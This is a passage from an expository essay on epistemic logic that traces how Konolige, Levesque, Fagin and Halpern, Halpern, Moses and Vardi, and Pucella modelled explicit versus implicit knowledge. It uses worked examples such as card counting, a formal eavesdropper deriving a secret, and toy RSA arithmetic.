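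Fine distinctions between stored sentences can also matter. Konolige describes programs in the style of PLANNER, an early language for automated reasoning, which use a stored conditional in one direction only. Such a program infers B from "if A then B" and A, but it will not infer "not A" from "not B" unless someone also stores "if not B then not A". The two conditionals are logically equivalent, and in Levesque's logic an agent who explicitly believes one explicitly believes the other. But the program behaves differently depending on which one is in memory, so a modeller who wants to predict its answers has to distinguish them.

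The same goes for limited effort. Levesque's logic describes one kind of imperfect reasoner, who always misses the same kinds of inference. It can't distinguish an agent who searches two moves ahead from one who searches twenty, while in Konolige's model the two agents have different values of N. But the modeller chooses the rules in Konolige's model, and his theory requires only that they be sound and meet the other formal conditions. Levesque can explain why certain beliefs go together, whereas Konolige leaves the modeller to find out which ones do for each agent. That seems right for a theory of what answers real programs give.

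Konolige later defended the stored-sentence model in *What Awareness Isn't* (1986). Its subtitle describes a "sentential view" of implicit and explicit belief, the terms Levesque had used. By the mid-1990s logicians had recast both models as algorithms that an agent runs to answer questions.

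## 1988 to 1994: explicit knowledge as awareness, then as the output of an algorithm

Sometimes an agent fails to know something because it has never thought of the subject. Konolige's missing rules and Levesque's impossible situations don't describe this case well. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, built a logic for it, based on the principle that people must be aware of a concept before they can have beliefs about it. The same paper extends Levesque's logic to several agents and presents another logic in which one agent is a society of minds whose beliefs can contradict each other. In the full article, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), they stressed that logical omniscience has several sources.

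### Awareness as a filter

In their textbook, Fagin and colleagues imagine asking someone who doesn't follow computer jargon whether the price of SIMMs (memory modules of the early 1990s) is going down. The person doesn't know, and doesn't know that they don't know, because they have never come across the concept. *Interactive Unawareness Revisited*, by Halpern and Leandro Rêgo, gives the example of a novice investor who has never heard of the price-earnings ratio, though it is relevant to which stocks to buy.

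The logic keeps the possible-worlds model and adds, for each state, a set of sentences that the agent is aware of there. K keeps its definition, and there are two new operators:

Aφ is true in a state when φ belongs to the agent's awareness set there. Xφ is true in a state when both Kφ and Aφ are.

An agent explicitly knows a formula when it implicitly knows the formula and the formula is in its awareness set. If that set is empty, the agent explicitly knows nothing, but its implicit knowledge is unchanged.

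In the version of Zoe's example where the hen and the dog always go out together, clucking gives her implicit knowledge of the dog. A modeller can now leave "there is a dog in the yard" out of her awareness set, and she no longer explicitly knows it.

The filter blocks every form of omniscience. An agent may lack explicit knowledge of "p or not p", or may explicitly know p and "if p then q" without explicitly knowing q. It may even explicitly know "φ or ψ" but not "ψ or φ". Levesque thought this last result absurd, but Fagin and colleagues defend it. A program that works on the left half first may find at once that φ is true, yet get stuck if ψ comes first. They illustrate the effect of order with the product 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 0, which is easier to work out starting from the zero.

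Each law of implicit knowledge nevertheless has a counterpart for explicit knowledge, with a condition about awareness added.

| Implicit knowledge | Explicit knowledge |
|---|---|
| The agent knows every logical truth | The agent knows every logical truth it is aware of |
| Kφ and K(φ → ψ) give Kψ | Xφ, X(φ → ψ) and Aψ give Xψ |
| Kφ gives KKφ | Xφ and A(Xφ) give XXφ, if awareness is the same in indistinguishable states |
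| ¬Kφ gives K¬Kφ | ¬Xφ and A(¬Xφ) give X¬Xφ, on the same condition |

The condition in the last two rows is necessary because nothing so far prevents an agent's awareness from differing between worlds she cannot tell apart. Suppose Zoe cannot tell w1 from w2, but is aware of the sentence about the hen only in w1. In w1 she explicitly knows that there is a hen, but in w2 she does not, so her information in w1 does not settle whether she explicitly knows it.

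### What an arbitrary set leaves unexplained

Fagin and colleagues deliberately leave the meaning of awareness open. It may mean that the agent is familiar with everything φ mentions, that it can figure out whether φ is true, or that it can compute the answer within a given time.

Awareness of SIMMs is naturally read as familiarity. Halpern and Rêgo discuss a version in which an agent is aware of a sentence exactly when it is aware of every simple sentence inside it. If Zoe has heard of the hen and the dog, she is then aware of every sentence built from "there is a hen" and "there is a dog", however long, and explicitly knows each one that her information settles. She is therefore logically omniscient within that vocabulary. This version handles the student wondering whether 8051 is composite even less well. She is aware of the sentence and it is true in every world, so she counts as explicitly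 knowing the answer while she is still trying to work it out.

A modeller can avoid this by switching to the second reading and leaving "8051 is composite" out of the agent's awareness set because the agent cannot figure it out. The logic then gives the right verdict, but only because the modeller put it there. If she makes any collection of sentences about the world that an agent's information settles into its awareness set, the agent explicitly knows exactly those sentences. Since the logic can reproduce any such pattern, it gives no reason to expect one pattern over another.

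Conditions on the awareness set can strengthen the logic, sometimes more than the modeller wants. The seemingly harmless assumption that an agent who is aware of a sentence is aware of its parts brings back one of the main forms of omniscience. Suppose that such an agent explicitly knows φ and "if φ then ψ". It is aware of the conditional, and so of ψ. It also implicitly knows ψ, because K is closed under consequence. It therefore explicitly knows ψ. Fagin and colleagues consider the assumption unsuitable for agents with limited computing power, since a program can recognise "φ or not φ" as true without first evaluating φ.

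Later logicians have complained about the vagueness. Emiliano Lorini's *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) calls the notion of awareness "intrinsically polysemic and ambiguous" and quotes Fagin and Halpern's own admission that it has several interpretations. *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* finds the approach simple and flexible but doubts that "implicit belief plus awareness" makes the distinction intuitive. *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025) no longer equates explicit knowledge with implicit knowledge plus awareness, so an agent can be aware of something it implicitly knows and still not know it explicitly. The vagueness was partly deliberate, however, and Fagin and colleagues themselves recommend looking for natural notions of awareness to use in the definition.

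### An algorithm inside the agent's state

The most developed candidate replaces the set with a computation. Yoram Moses gave the first algorithmic definition of knowledge in 1988, in a paper on resource-bounded knowledge. A year earlier, Rohit Parikh had proposed that an agent knows φ in a linguistic sense if it says "Yes" when asked about φ and its answers are never wrong. *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), by Halpern, Moses and Vardi, builds on Moses's work and starts from the practical point that an agent can act only on what it can compute.

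They kept the model of runs that Halpern and Moses had used for computer networks, in which each agent has some local state at each moment. The new element is that a local state is now a pair (alg, data). The data record what the agent has observed, and alg is the agent's knowledge algorithm. The algorithm takes a sentence and the data as input, always terminates, and outputs "Yes", "No" or "?". K has the same definition as before, and explicit knowledge gets a new one:

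> Xφ is true in the state (alg, data) exactly when alg, run on φ and data, outputs "Yes".

"No" means that the agent does not know φ to be true, which is different from knowing that φ is false. "?" means that the agent could not work out whether it knows φ. Xφ is false in both cases, and Halpern and Riccardo Pucella later noted in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* that the formulas of the logic cannot distinguish the two.

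The agent's state specifies which algorithm the agent would use at that moment. It would not be enough to require that some algorithm the agent could run gives the right answer. At any given moment Kφ is either true or false, so either the algorithm that always outputs "Yes" or the one that always outputs "No" is correct, and anybody can run both. The student asked whether 8051 is composite would then have a correct algorithm before doing any arithmetic. Halpern and colleagues answer that part of having an algorithm is knowing when to use it, which is why they write one particular algorithm into the state. The agent can have a different algorithm at another moment, and what it learns may even enable it to devise a new one.

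The pair also separates know-how, which is in the algorithm, from knowledge of facts, which is in the data. Where to draw the line is sometimes a matter of taste. A cryptographic key, for example, can count as data or as part of a decryption algorithm.

### Soundness and completeness

The definition so far allows an algorithm to output "Yes" when φ is false, so X is a notion of belief. Halpern and colleagues add two optional requirements.

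- An algorithm is **sound** if its definite outputs are always right. Wherever the agent uses it, and for every sentence φ, "Yes" implies that Kφ is true and "No" implies that Kφ is false.
- An algorithm is **complete** if it always gives a definite output. Wherever the agent uses it, and for every φ, it outputs "Yes" or "No" and never "?".

Neither requirement is worth much alone. An algorithm that outputs "?" to everything is sound, and one that outputs "Yes" to everything is complete.

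Zoe's yard illustrates how they interact. If she hears clucking in the earlier model with all four worlds, her information leaves two worlds possible, one with a dog and one without. The table compares three algorithms she might have.

| Algorithm | "There is a hen" | "There is a hen or a dog" | "There is a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only what she heard | Yes | ? | ? |
| Evaluates the sentence in both remaining worlds | Yes | Yes | No |
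| Takes for granted that the two animals go out together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Does she implicitly know it?* | *yes* | *yes* | *no* |

On these sentences, the reporting algorithm is sound but not complete, while the evaluating algorithm is both. The algorithm that assumes the regularity always gives a definite output, but its "Yes" about the dog is wrong.

If the algorithm is sound, Xφ implies Kφ, because Xφ means that the output was "Yes", and a sound algorithm outputs "Yes" only where Kφ is true. Since K is S5 knowledge, Kφ implies φ, so whatever the agent explicitly knows is true. The converse, Kφ → Xφ, also requires completeness. Suppose Kφ is true. A complete algorithm outputs either "Yes" or "No", and a sound one outputs "No" only where Kφ is false, so the output is "Yes" and Xφ is true. With a sound and complete algorithm, X and K therefore coincide, and the agent is logically omniscient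 again.

An agent can explicitly know every tautology without being able to solve the hard problem of recognising which sentences are tautologies. Fagin and colleagues describe an agent, Alice, whose information leaves only three possible states. Even with modest resources, she may be able to check a sentence in each of them, and she will then explicitly know every tautology, since tautologies are true in all three. She finds out that a sentence is true in her three states, but not whether it is true in all others. Computing what an agent knows is therefore a different problem from testing whether a sentence is valid, and it can be far easier. It becomes hard when the agent's information leaves a huge number of states, or when she has no method for checking them.

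Full completeness is usually too strong a requirement, because a program that has to decide between a few actions consults its knowledge on only a few questions, and only in certain states. Halpern and colleagues therefore also define completeness relative to a set of sentences and a set of possible data. They connect soundness with an agent's rationality, since a rational agent would not want to act on false information, and completeness with its expertise, since a more expert agent has to output "?" less often.

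Soundness depends on the system as well as on the algorithm. If the modeller deletes the two worlds in which the hen and the dog are apart, Zoe's third algorithm becomes sound on these sentences without any change to its instructions, even if she has no reason to assume that the animals are always together. The effect is stronger in mathematics, because a truth such as "8051 = 83 × 97" holds in every world. An algorithm that outputs "Yes" to that sentence and "?" to all others is therefore sound, even if the student using it only guessed that the sentence was true. Soundness rules out wrong answers, but for necessary truths it does not distinguish a lucky guess from a reasoned answer.

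### What an agent knows about its own answers

Algorithmic knowledge also has a property that awareness logic lacked. If the agent cannot distinguish two states, it has the same local state in both, which now means the same algorithm and the same data. The algorithm therefore gives the same output in both. If Xφ is true in one, it is true in the other, and so:

> Xφ → KXφ and ¬Xφ → K¬Xφ

Both hold whether or not the algorithm is sound. An agent always implicitly knows whether it has algorithmic knowledge of φ, but it may not explicitly know this, since the algorithm may output "Yes" for φ and "?" for the sentence "I explicitly know φ".

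For sound algorithms, the awareness definition of explicit knowledge follows from the algorithmic one. Suppose the agent is aware of φ when its algorithm outputs "Yes" or "No" for φ, and unaware of it when the output is "?". Then Xφ is true exactly when Kφ and Aφ are both true. If Xφ is true, the output is "Yes", so Aφ is true by definition and Kφ is true by soundness. Conversely, if Aφ and Kφ are both true, the output is "Yes" or "No", and soundness excludes "No", so the output is "Yes" and Xφ is true. Fagin and colleagues conclude that every system with sound algorithms has a matching awareness model, in which the same formulas are true at the corresponding points.

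This makes the contents of the awareness set a fact about a program, which a modeller can find out by running it. But "awareness" no longer means what it did in the SIMMs example. Someone whose algorithm outputs "No" by a crude rule now counts as aware of a question, while someone who has thought about it all day without result does not.

### Card counters

Blackjack is a good illustration because a better player's advantage comes from two separate sources. Players and dealer each try to get as close as possible to 21 without going over. The dealer uses the same pack for successive hands, so the cards already played change the odds in later hands. In 1961 the mathematician Edward Thorp settled an open question in *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One* by showing that the game has a strategy markedly favourable to the player. A shortage of fives helps the player more than a shortage of any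 other card. According to Time's *Games: Beating the Dealer*, the player's edge is 3.29 per cent once all four fives are out, or odds of roughly 52 to 48.

Suppose this has just happened, and ignore the effect of the other cards. Dana, Eli and Finn are at the table, and the sentence in question is "the odds on the next hand favour the player".

Dana has counted the fives and knows Thorp's result. Her data contain the four fives, her algorithm outputs "Yes", and she can raise her bet.

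Eli has seen the same cards and remembers them, but he plays by a simple rule based only on his own hand and the dealer's exposed card. The cards left in the pack and the rules of the game determine the odds, so the odds are favourable in every state compatible with his data. He therefore implicitly knows that the odds favour him, but his algorithm outputs "?".

Finn knows Thorp's result as well as Dana does, but he was on the phone when the fives were dealt. His data are compatible with states in which the fives are still in the pack and the odds are against him. He therefore doesn't know even implicitly that the odds favor him, and a sound algorithm cannot output "Yes".

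A lesson in card counting would help Eli at once but not Finn, who needed to see the cards. A logic with only K cannot distinguish Dana from Eli, and one with only X cannot distinguish Eli from Finn.

Real card-counting systems differ in both the data players keep and the algorithms they apply to them. In Thorp's ten-count, as Fagin and colleagues describe it, the player tracks how many tens and face cards are left in the pack and how many other cards. A full pack has 16 of the former and 36 of the latter, a ratio of 2.25 other cards to each ten or face card, and the player's decisions depend on how this ratio changes. A player who counts fives watches the same cards, and both players may be trying to take whatever action they know to be most profitable, but they will sometimes act differently. Halpern and colleagues make the same point about traders in financial markets, who differ both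 in their raw information and in how they interpret it.

### Konolige's and Levesque's agents as algorithms

Both models of the previous decade can be expressed in the new one, with some loss. For Konolige's model, the agent's data contain the base sentences, and the algorithm tests whether φ can be derived from them using the agent's rules. If Zoe has stored the two premises about the hen and the dog but lacks modus ponens, the algorithm finds no derivation of "there is a dog". It should then output "?" rather than "No", which would be unsound because the dog's presence follows from true sentences she has stored, so she implicitly knows it. When the rules are incomplete, failing to derive φ doesn't show whether the agent's information settles φ.

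The translation needs a finite base and a decidable set of rules, meaning that some procedure always stops with a correct answer about whether a derivation exists. Konolige also allowed undecidable sets. For those, a program can list derivations one by one, but if φ has not appeared yet, there may be no way to tell whether it ever will. Halpern and colleagues require every knowledge algorithm to stop, so in such a case it eventually has to output "?", and it misses some sentences that Konolige's agent believes. They remark that they could have covered his model in full by allowing algorithms that run forever.

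Levesque's explicit belief can be treated as the output of an algorithm when the knowledge base and the queries are both in clause form. The algorithm runs his fast test for explicit belief and outputs "Yes" if the test succeeds and "?" otherwise. It is sound because, by Levesque's theorem, whenever the test succeeds, the queried sentence follows from the knowledge base in classical logic.

The algorithm is incomplete because it outputs "?" whenever the test misses a consequence, as it does with modus ponens. Any fast algorithm probably has some gap like this. The partial and contradictory situations no longer represent what the agent has in mind, but they are still useful for explaining which questions get a "Yes".

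Rewriting sentences into clauses is also less of a worry in this setting. Fagin and colleagues point out that a knowledge base can convert each new fact as it arrives. A single fact is usually short compared with everything already stored, so even an exponential increase in its length may be tolerable.

### How soon the answer must come

Ho Ngoc Duc objected that all of this still describes implicit knowledge. A map determines the shortest route and a chess position determines the best move, but that is no use to a travelling salesman choosing a route or a player with a minute left. In *On the Epistemic Foundations of Agent Theories*, Ho therefore reserves "explicit" for what an agent has available immediately. By that standard, Levesque's explicit belief and Konolige's deduction model are both theories of implicit belief, because the agent has to infer what it "believes" before it can use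 it. In *Resource-Bounded Reasoning about Knowledge*, Ho (2001) makes the same objection to Halpern, Moses and Vardi, since an agent whose algorithm would output "Yes" still has to run it.

This is right about the bare definition of X, which leaves out how long the algorithm takes. But Halpern and colleagues had dealt with this in 1994 by distinguishing two kinds of time. Time in a run advances in rounds, and the modeller chooses the length of a round, which might be long enough for every computer in a network to send a message to all the others. Computation time is counted in machine instructions. An algorithm must finish within one round, so a modeller who wants to describe a longer computation has to split it over successive states.

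In the contest problem, suppose that the student tests 8051 by dividing it by the prime numbers in order, reaching 83 on the twenty-third division. If a round is one division, her data after each round record the divisions so far, and her algorithm only checks whether one of them came out exactly. For the sentence "8051 is composite", it outputs "?" for the first twenty-two rounds and "Yes" after the twenty-third. Kφ is true throughout, but Xφ becomes true only when she finds the factor. If a round is instead five minutes, all the divisions fit in one round, and Xφ is true from the start.

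Halpern and colleagues treat the step logic of Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis as a case of this kind. The local state is the set of sentences the agent has deduced so far, each round adds one inference, and the algorithm checks whether φ is in the set. Whether Ho's objection holds therefore depends on the length of the round. If a round is shorter than the time the agent has to act, X is explicit enough for any practical purpose. But the definitions also allow the modeller to choose a longer round, and X then includes answers that will come too late.

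Ho's own proposal writes the time into the formulas. Kⁿφ means that the agent, if it chooses to, can reliably establish φ within n units of time, whether by deduction, by looking in a reference book or by asking an expert. K⁰φ is explicit knowledge, and implicit knowledge means that Kⁿφ holds for some n. The basic laws are modest:

- What an agent can establish in n units, it can establish in any longer time.
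- If it can establish φ in some time, and "if φ then ψ" in some time, it can establish ψ in some time.
- It can establish every theorem of the logic in some time.

The agent may know φ and "if φ then ψ" at time 0 without knowing ψ at time 0, but it can always come to know ψ eventually. Ho wanted to model agents between perfect reasoners and the "complete idiots" that logics without omniscience also allow. To say how long a particular answer takes, he would add results from complexity theory about that kind of problem.

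This has an advantage over the 1994 model, in which a modeller must look at later states to compare what an agent knows now with what it could know later. But the laws assume that every agent can eventually prove everything provable, so they cannot represent Konolige's algebra student, who lacks a rule. A knowledge algorithm can represent her easily by outputting "?" however long she waits.

### The price of allowing any algorithm

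That ease comes from placing no limits on what a knowledge algorithm may do. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that, without such limits, X has no interesting laws of its own. An algorithm can output "Yes" for "φ and ψ" but "?" for φ, or "Yes" for both φ and "if φ then ψ" but "?" for ψ. An unsound algorithm can output "Yes" for both φ and "not φ". The two laws about self-knowledge connect X with K, and soundness adds a third connection, Xφ → Kφ, but none of them lets anyone predict one "Yes" from another.

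Like arbitrary awareness sets, arbitrary algorithms give no general laws of explicit knowledge. The algorithmic model is better in one respect, because when the agent is an actual program, two people who examine it will agree about what it explicitly knows. To get general laws, the modeller has to restrict the algorithms. In 1999 R. Ramanujam had every agent run the same procedure, which checks a sentence in the part of the model that the agent can see. Another way is to require each algorithm to apply a fixed set of inference rules to what the agent has observed.

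## 2004 to 2006: one logic in which observations define both kinds of knowledge

Pucella (2006), in *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, developed a logic in which an agent's observations define both its explicit and its implicit knowledge, after a preliminary version in 2004. An agent explicitly knows whatever it can derive from its observations by its own rules, much as in Konolige's model. It implicitly knows whatever is true in every state where it has the same observations. Its observations therefore determine which states it can tell apart and supply the premises for its deductions. Konolige had described agents only by their rules and stored sentences, without possible worlds, and the 1994 model did not restrict what an algorithm could do with the agent's data.

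The logic came out of work on secure communication, in which Pucella and Halpern had modelled an eavesdropper as an agent with a knowledge algorithm. Security researchers usually assume an eavesdropper has a few specific abilities, such as splitting a message into parts and decrypting it with the right key, and these are natural to write as rules.

### Rules and derivations

The rules apply to terms, which are expressions built from constants and operations. With the constants "hen" and "dog" for the animals that might be in Zoe's yard, the term ob(hen) stands for "Zoe has observed that there is a hen". A rule has the form

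> t₁, …, tₙ ▷ t

and lets an agent who has all the terms on the left derive the term on the right. Rules may contain variables, which stand for any term. For example, ob(x) ▷ x takes the agent from having observed a fact to the fact itself.

A derivation is a finite list of terms, each either a premise or the result of applying a rule to terms earlier in the list. If Zoe's only premise is ob(hen), and her rules are ob(x) ▷ x and hen ▷ dog, then "ob(hen), hen, dog" is a derivation of "dog". Without the rule hen ▷ dog, she can derive "hen" but not "dog".

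Pucella requires that some procedure can always decide whether a derivation exists. A knowledge algorithm can run this procedure and output "Yes" if there is a derivation and "?" if there is none, so the logic is a special case of the 1994 model. Under this restriction, explicit knowledge obeys laws again. For example, if Zoe's rules include hen ▷ dog, then X(hen) → X(dog) is true in every state. Laws like this one yield complete axioms for the logic.

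Every formula also has a matching term. "There is a hen and no dog" becomes and(hen, not(dog)), and the operations know and xknow represent K and X. An agent can therefore have rules for "and" and "not", or for reasoning about its own knowledge, but only those the modeller gives it.

### One set with two uses

A state is a pair (e, O). The first part, e, describes the agent's surroundings, and O is the set of facts that the agent has observed. The state is a snapshot, which leaves out how and when the agent made the observations. Zoe's four worlds become four states:

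| State | In the yard (e) | Observed (O) |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | hen and dog | {hen} |
| w2 | hen only | {hen} |
| w3 | dog only | empty |
| w4 | neither | empty |

The logic has one operator for observation and two for knowledge:

> Ob(p) is true in (e, O) when p belongs to O.
>
> Kφ is true in (e, O) when φ is true in every state of the model whose second part is also O.
>
> Xφ is true in (e, O) when the agent's rules derive the term for φ from the premises ob(p), one for each p in O.

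The condition for K uses O only to check whether two states have the same observations, so replacing "hen" with "noise" throughout the third column would leave all of Zoe's implicit knowledge about the yard unchanged. The condition for X uses the contents of O and doesn't refer to any other state.

An agent can therefore have either kind of knowledge without the other. If the modeller deletes w2 and w3 because the animals always go out together, K(dog) becomes true in w1, but X(dog) remains false unless Zoe has the rule hen ▷ dog. If the modeller instead keeps all four states and gives her that rule, X(dog) is true in w2, where there is no dog, and K(dog) is false.

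### The eavesdropper

In 1983 Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described what has become the standard eavesdropper in the study of security protocols. She can take messages apart and decrypt them with keys that she has, but she cannot break the encryption. Call her Eve. In the terms below, recv(x) means that Eve has received x, and has(x) that she has x. The term encr(x, y) is x encrypted with the key y, conc(x, y) is x followed by y, and inv(y) is the key that undoes encryption with y. Four rules describe her abilities:

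| Rule | What it allows |
|---|---|
| recv(x) ▷ has(x) | Eve has whatever she receives |
| has(inv(y)), has(encr(x, y)) ▷ has(x) | With the right key, she can open an encrypted message |
| has(conc(x, y)) ▷ has(x) | She can split off the first part of a message |
| has(conc(x, y)) ▷ has(y) | She can split off the second part |

A fifth rule, ob(x) ▷ x, connects these to her observations, which are all of the form "I have received such and such".

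The model also needs a definition of when has(x) is true that doesn't depend on what Eve can derive. Pucella makes has(x) true when x is part of a message Eve has intercepted, and counts the contents of an encrypted message as part of it even if she can't decrypt it.

Let m be a secret message, and compare two states:

- In s1, Eve has received encr(m, k₁) and encr(inv(k₁), k₂). That is, she has the secret locked with one key, and the key that would open it locked with another.
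- In s2, she has received both of these and also inv(k₂), which opens the second lock.

In s2 she can derive has(m) as follows:

| Step | Term | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ob(recv(inv(k₂))) | observation |
| 2 | recv(inv(k₂)) | 1, by ob(x) ▷ x |
| 3 | has(inv(k₂)) | 2, by the rule for receiving |
| 4 | ob(recv(encr(inv(k₁), k₂))) | observation |
| 5 | recv(encr(inv(k₁), k₂)) | 4, by ob(x) ▷ x |
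| 6 | has(encr(inv(k₁), k₂)) | 5, by the rule for receiving |
| 7 | has(inv(k₁)) | 3 and 6, by the rule for decryption |
| 8 | ob(recv(encr(m, k₁))) | observation |
| 9 | recv(encr(m, k₁)) | 8, by ob(x) ▷ x |
| 10 | has(encr(m, k₁)) | 9, by the rule for receiving |
| 11 | has(m) | 7 and 10, by the rule for decryption |

So X(has(m)) is true in s2. In s1, steps 1 to 3 are missing. Eve can derive only the six terms in steps 4 to 6 and 8 to 10, because the decryption rule needs a key and she can't obtain either key. X(has(m)) is therefore false in s1.

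K(has(m)) is true in both states. In any state where Eve has the same observations as in s1, she has intercepted encr(m, k₁), and m is part of that message, so has(m) is true. The same argument works for s2. In s1 Eve therefore implicitly knows that she has the secret but doesn't explicitly know it.

For this reason, *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis* (Halpern and Pucella, 2012) defines confidentiality by requiring that X(has(m)) be false for the eavesdropper. It rejects a definition that requires K(has(m)) to be false, because intercepting the ciphertext would then violate confidentiality even without the key.

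### What Eve observes

It may seem wrong that Eve implicitly knows anything about a message she cannot read. Whether she does depends on what the modeller counts as an observation. There are at least three options, and they give different answers about a message that Eve cannot open:

| What O records | Message encrypted with a public key | Message encrypted with a one-time pad |
|---|---|---|
| The whole term, contents included | K | K |
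| The bits Eve intercepts | K | not K |
| A blank in place of anything she cannot open | not K | not K |

The example above uses whole terms. Because the term encr(m, k₁) contains m, two states with different secrets have different sets O, even if Eve could not tell the ciphertexts apart. O therefore contains more than she can read without inference.

If O contains only bits, does Eve implicitly know which message the sender sent? *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) proposed public-key encryption, in which everyone may know the key that encrypts, but only the recipient has the key that decrypts. The number from the contest problem, 8051, can illustrate RSA, the best-known scheme. Suppose Alice's public key consists of the numbers 8051 and 5. To send her the number 7, Bob computes 7⁵ = 16,807, divides by 8051 and sends the remainder, 705. Alice chose the factors 83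 and 97 herself, so she could work out a private key, 3149. If she raises 705 to that power and takes the remainder on division by 8051, she gets 7 back.

Eve observes the public key and the number 705. Only 7, among the messages from 0 to 8050, gives the remainder 705. Bob's message is therefore 7 in every state where Eve has these observations, so she implicitly knows it. To know it explicitly, she would have to factor 8051, or encrypt 0, 1, 2 and so on until she got 705. Neither method is practical with real keys, which are hundreds of digits long.

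The same holds for any public-key scheme that never decrypts wrongly. If one ciphertext could come from two messages under the same public key, Alice's private key would give the same result for both, and would be wrong for one of them. *Impossibility of perfectly secret PKE* (2020) shows how an attacker with unlimited time can decrypt by running the key-generation program until it produces the right public key together with a private one. Diffie and Hellman had already made the general point that a cryptogram whose security is only computational contains enough information to determine the message. They wanted recovering the private key from the public one to take an impossibly large amount of computation, for example 10¹⁰⁰ instructions.

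They contrasted this with systems that resist unlimited computation because a cryptogram has several meaningful solutions. If each letter of an English word is replaced by another, XMD could be "now", "and" or "the". The one-time pad provides this resistance for every message by combining the message with a random key of the same length that is never reused. Suppose the message is a single bit, 1 for "attack" and 0 for "retreat", and the sender flips it if the key is 1. If Eve intercepts a 1, either the message was 1 and the key 0, or the message was 0 and the key 1. She observes the same thing in both states, so she does not know the message even implicitly, and no amount of reasoning could reveal it.

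It also matters which sentence K applies to. Halpern and Pucella allow encryption schemes in which different messages and keys can produce the same ciphertext, and they count x as part of a ciphertext if x could have been used to make it. By this definition, every one-bit message is part of Eve's ciphertext, 1. K(has(0)) and K(has(1)) are therefore both true, but Eve cannot tell from either what the sender wrote.

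The option in the last row of the table comes from the survey *Knowledge and Security* (Pucella 2013), which describes it as one way to make K suit cryptography. Before comparing two states, the modeller replaces every message that Eve cannot open with a blank. In s1 both ciphertexts become blanks, so she cannot tell s1 from a state in which she intercepted different secrets under different keys, and K(has(m)) is false. In s2 she can open everything, and K(has(m)) is true. K then agrees with X in both states, provided that the model contains the states with different secrets. If s1 were the only state in which Eve had received anything encrypted, she would count as knowing the contents, because no other state would look the same to her.

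The drawback is that the modeller has to work out what Eve can decrypt before deciding which states she can distinguish. K then already includes her powers of deduction and no longer describes what the observations settle by themselves. Bits are the right choice for K, but whole terms suit X, because the rules for Eve's reasoning need terms with parts to work on. If O contained only strings of bits, those rules would have to do the arithmetic of decryption, so using one set for both K and X causes a problem here.

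The order of observations can matter too. In a protocol that Halpern and Pucella call Duck-Duck-Goose, an agent sends the bits of her key one at a time. An eavesdropper who knows the protocol ends up with the whole key, but she cannot assemble it with the four rules. A rule for joining bits into keys would make her far too powerful, because once she had received a 0 and a 1 she could assemble every possible key. Halpern and Pucella instead use an algorithm that checks whether the recorded bits form the key. In Pucella's logic, O is a set, without order or repetition, so after the key 1011 it would contain only "received 0" and "received 1", and the eavesdropper would not know the key even implicitly. The modeller can fix this by making O a sequence, or by having each observation record its position, as in "the third bit is 1". A rule that joins bits by position then gives her the right key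 and no others.

### Explicit knowledge of things that are false

O records what the agent has observed, whether or not it is true. Suppose someone plays a recording of clucking in Zoe's empty yard, and O = {hen} in this state. She derives "hen" from ob(hen), so X(hen) is true although there is no hen. K(hen) is false, because the states she cannot distinguish from the actual one include the actual state itself, where there is no hen. She still knows implicitly that she has observed a hen, so K(Ob(hen)) is true, because she has made that observation in all of those states.

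Explicit knowledge implies truth (Xφ → φ) under two conditions. The agent's observations must be reliable, meaning that Ob(p) → p is true in every state of the model. Its rules must also preserve truth, so that whenever the terms on the left of a rule are true in a state, the term on the right is too. (Terms such as and(hen, dog) must have the same truth value as the formulas they stand for.) A derivation then starts from terms ob(p), which are true because p is in O, and each later step derives a true term from true terms.

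Xφ → Kφ also follows, because the agent derives the same formulas in every state with the same O, and all of them are true.

The condition on observations is a condition on the rule ob(x) ▷ x. A recording of clucking does not mislead an agent who lacks this rule. Zoe might instead have a more cautious rule that derives "hen" from ob(clucking) and ob(feathers) together. If nobody who plays recordings also scatters feathers, that rule preserves truth, and she explicitly knows only truths even though her hearing can deceive her.

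### Gaining observations and losing knowledge

A derivation still works if the agent has extra premises that it doesn't use. So if O is contained in O′, the agent explicitly knows in a state with O′ everything it explicitly knows in a state with O. Pucella notes that new observations therefore never remove explicit knowledge.

Implicit knowledge lacks this property, since states with different sets O belong to different groups, and nothing requires the larger set to have the smaller group. Consider a smoke alarm that always sounds when there is a fire, but sometimes also sounds when someone burns toast:

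| State | Fire | Observed (O) |
|---|---|---|
| a | no | empty |
| b | no | {alarm} |
| c | yes | {alarm} |

In a, the agent implicitly knows that there is no fire, because a is the only state without an alarm. There is still no fire in b, but the agent has made one more observation and cannot distinguish b from c, so it no longer knows that there is no fire.

Hintikka's picture of learning, in which new information only rules out worlds, does not allow for this. That picture fits when the agent could have been in the same surroundings without making the extra observation. Every situation possible after the observation was then also possible before it, so any fact about the surroundings that the agent knew is still true in all of them. The alarm example does not meet this condition because there is never a fire without an alarm.

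In state a, the silence is informative, but it is not a member of O, so it cannot be a premise. A rule with no premises that concludes not(fire) would also apply in c, where that conclusion is false. More generally, the agent can derive from {alarm} anything it can derive from an empty O. So if its rules preserve truth, it cannot explicitly know in a that there is no fire, although it knows this implicitly. Similarly, when Zoe hears nothing, her information settles that there is no hen, but she has no premise from which to derive it.

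The modeller can solve the problem by recording the silence as an observation, so that O is {quiet} in a. The groups and the agent's implicit knowledge about the fire stay the same, but the agent now has a premise, and the rule ob(quiet) ▷ not(fire) preserves truth. The algorithms of the 1994 model don't need this observation, because they receive all the agent's data and can check that they include no alarm.

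Agents are similarly limited in what they can derive about their own ignorance. If an agent with the rule x ▷ xknow(x) explicitly knows something, it also explicitly knows that it does. In s1, Eve does not explicitly know that she has the secret. She implicitly knows that she lacks this explicit knowledge, as an agent with any knowledge algorithm would. If she could also derive that she lacks it, the same derivation would work in s2, where she has all the observations of s1 and one more. But in s2 she does explicitly know that she has the secret, so the conclusion would be false. If her rules preserve truth, she therefore cannot explicitly know in s1 that she lacks this explicit knowledge.

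### The trap in "or"

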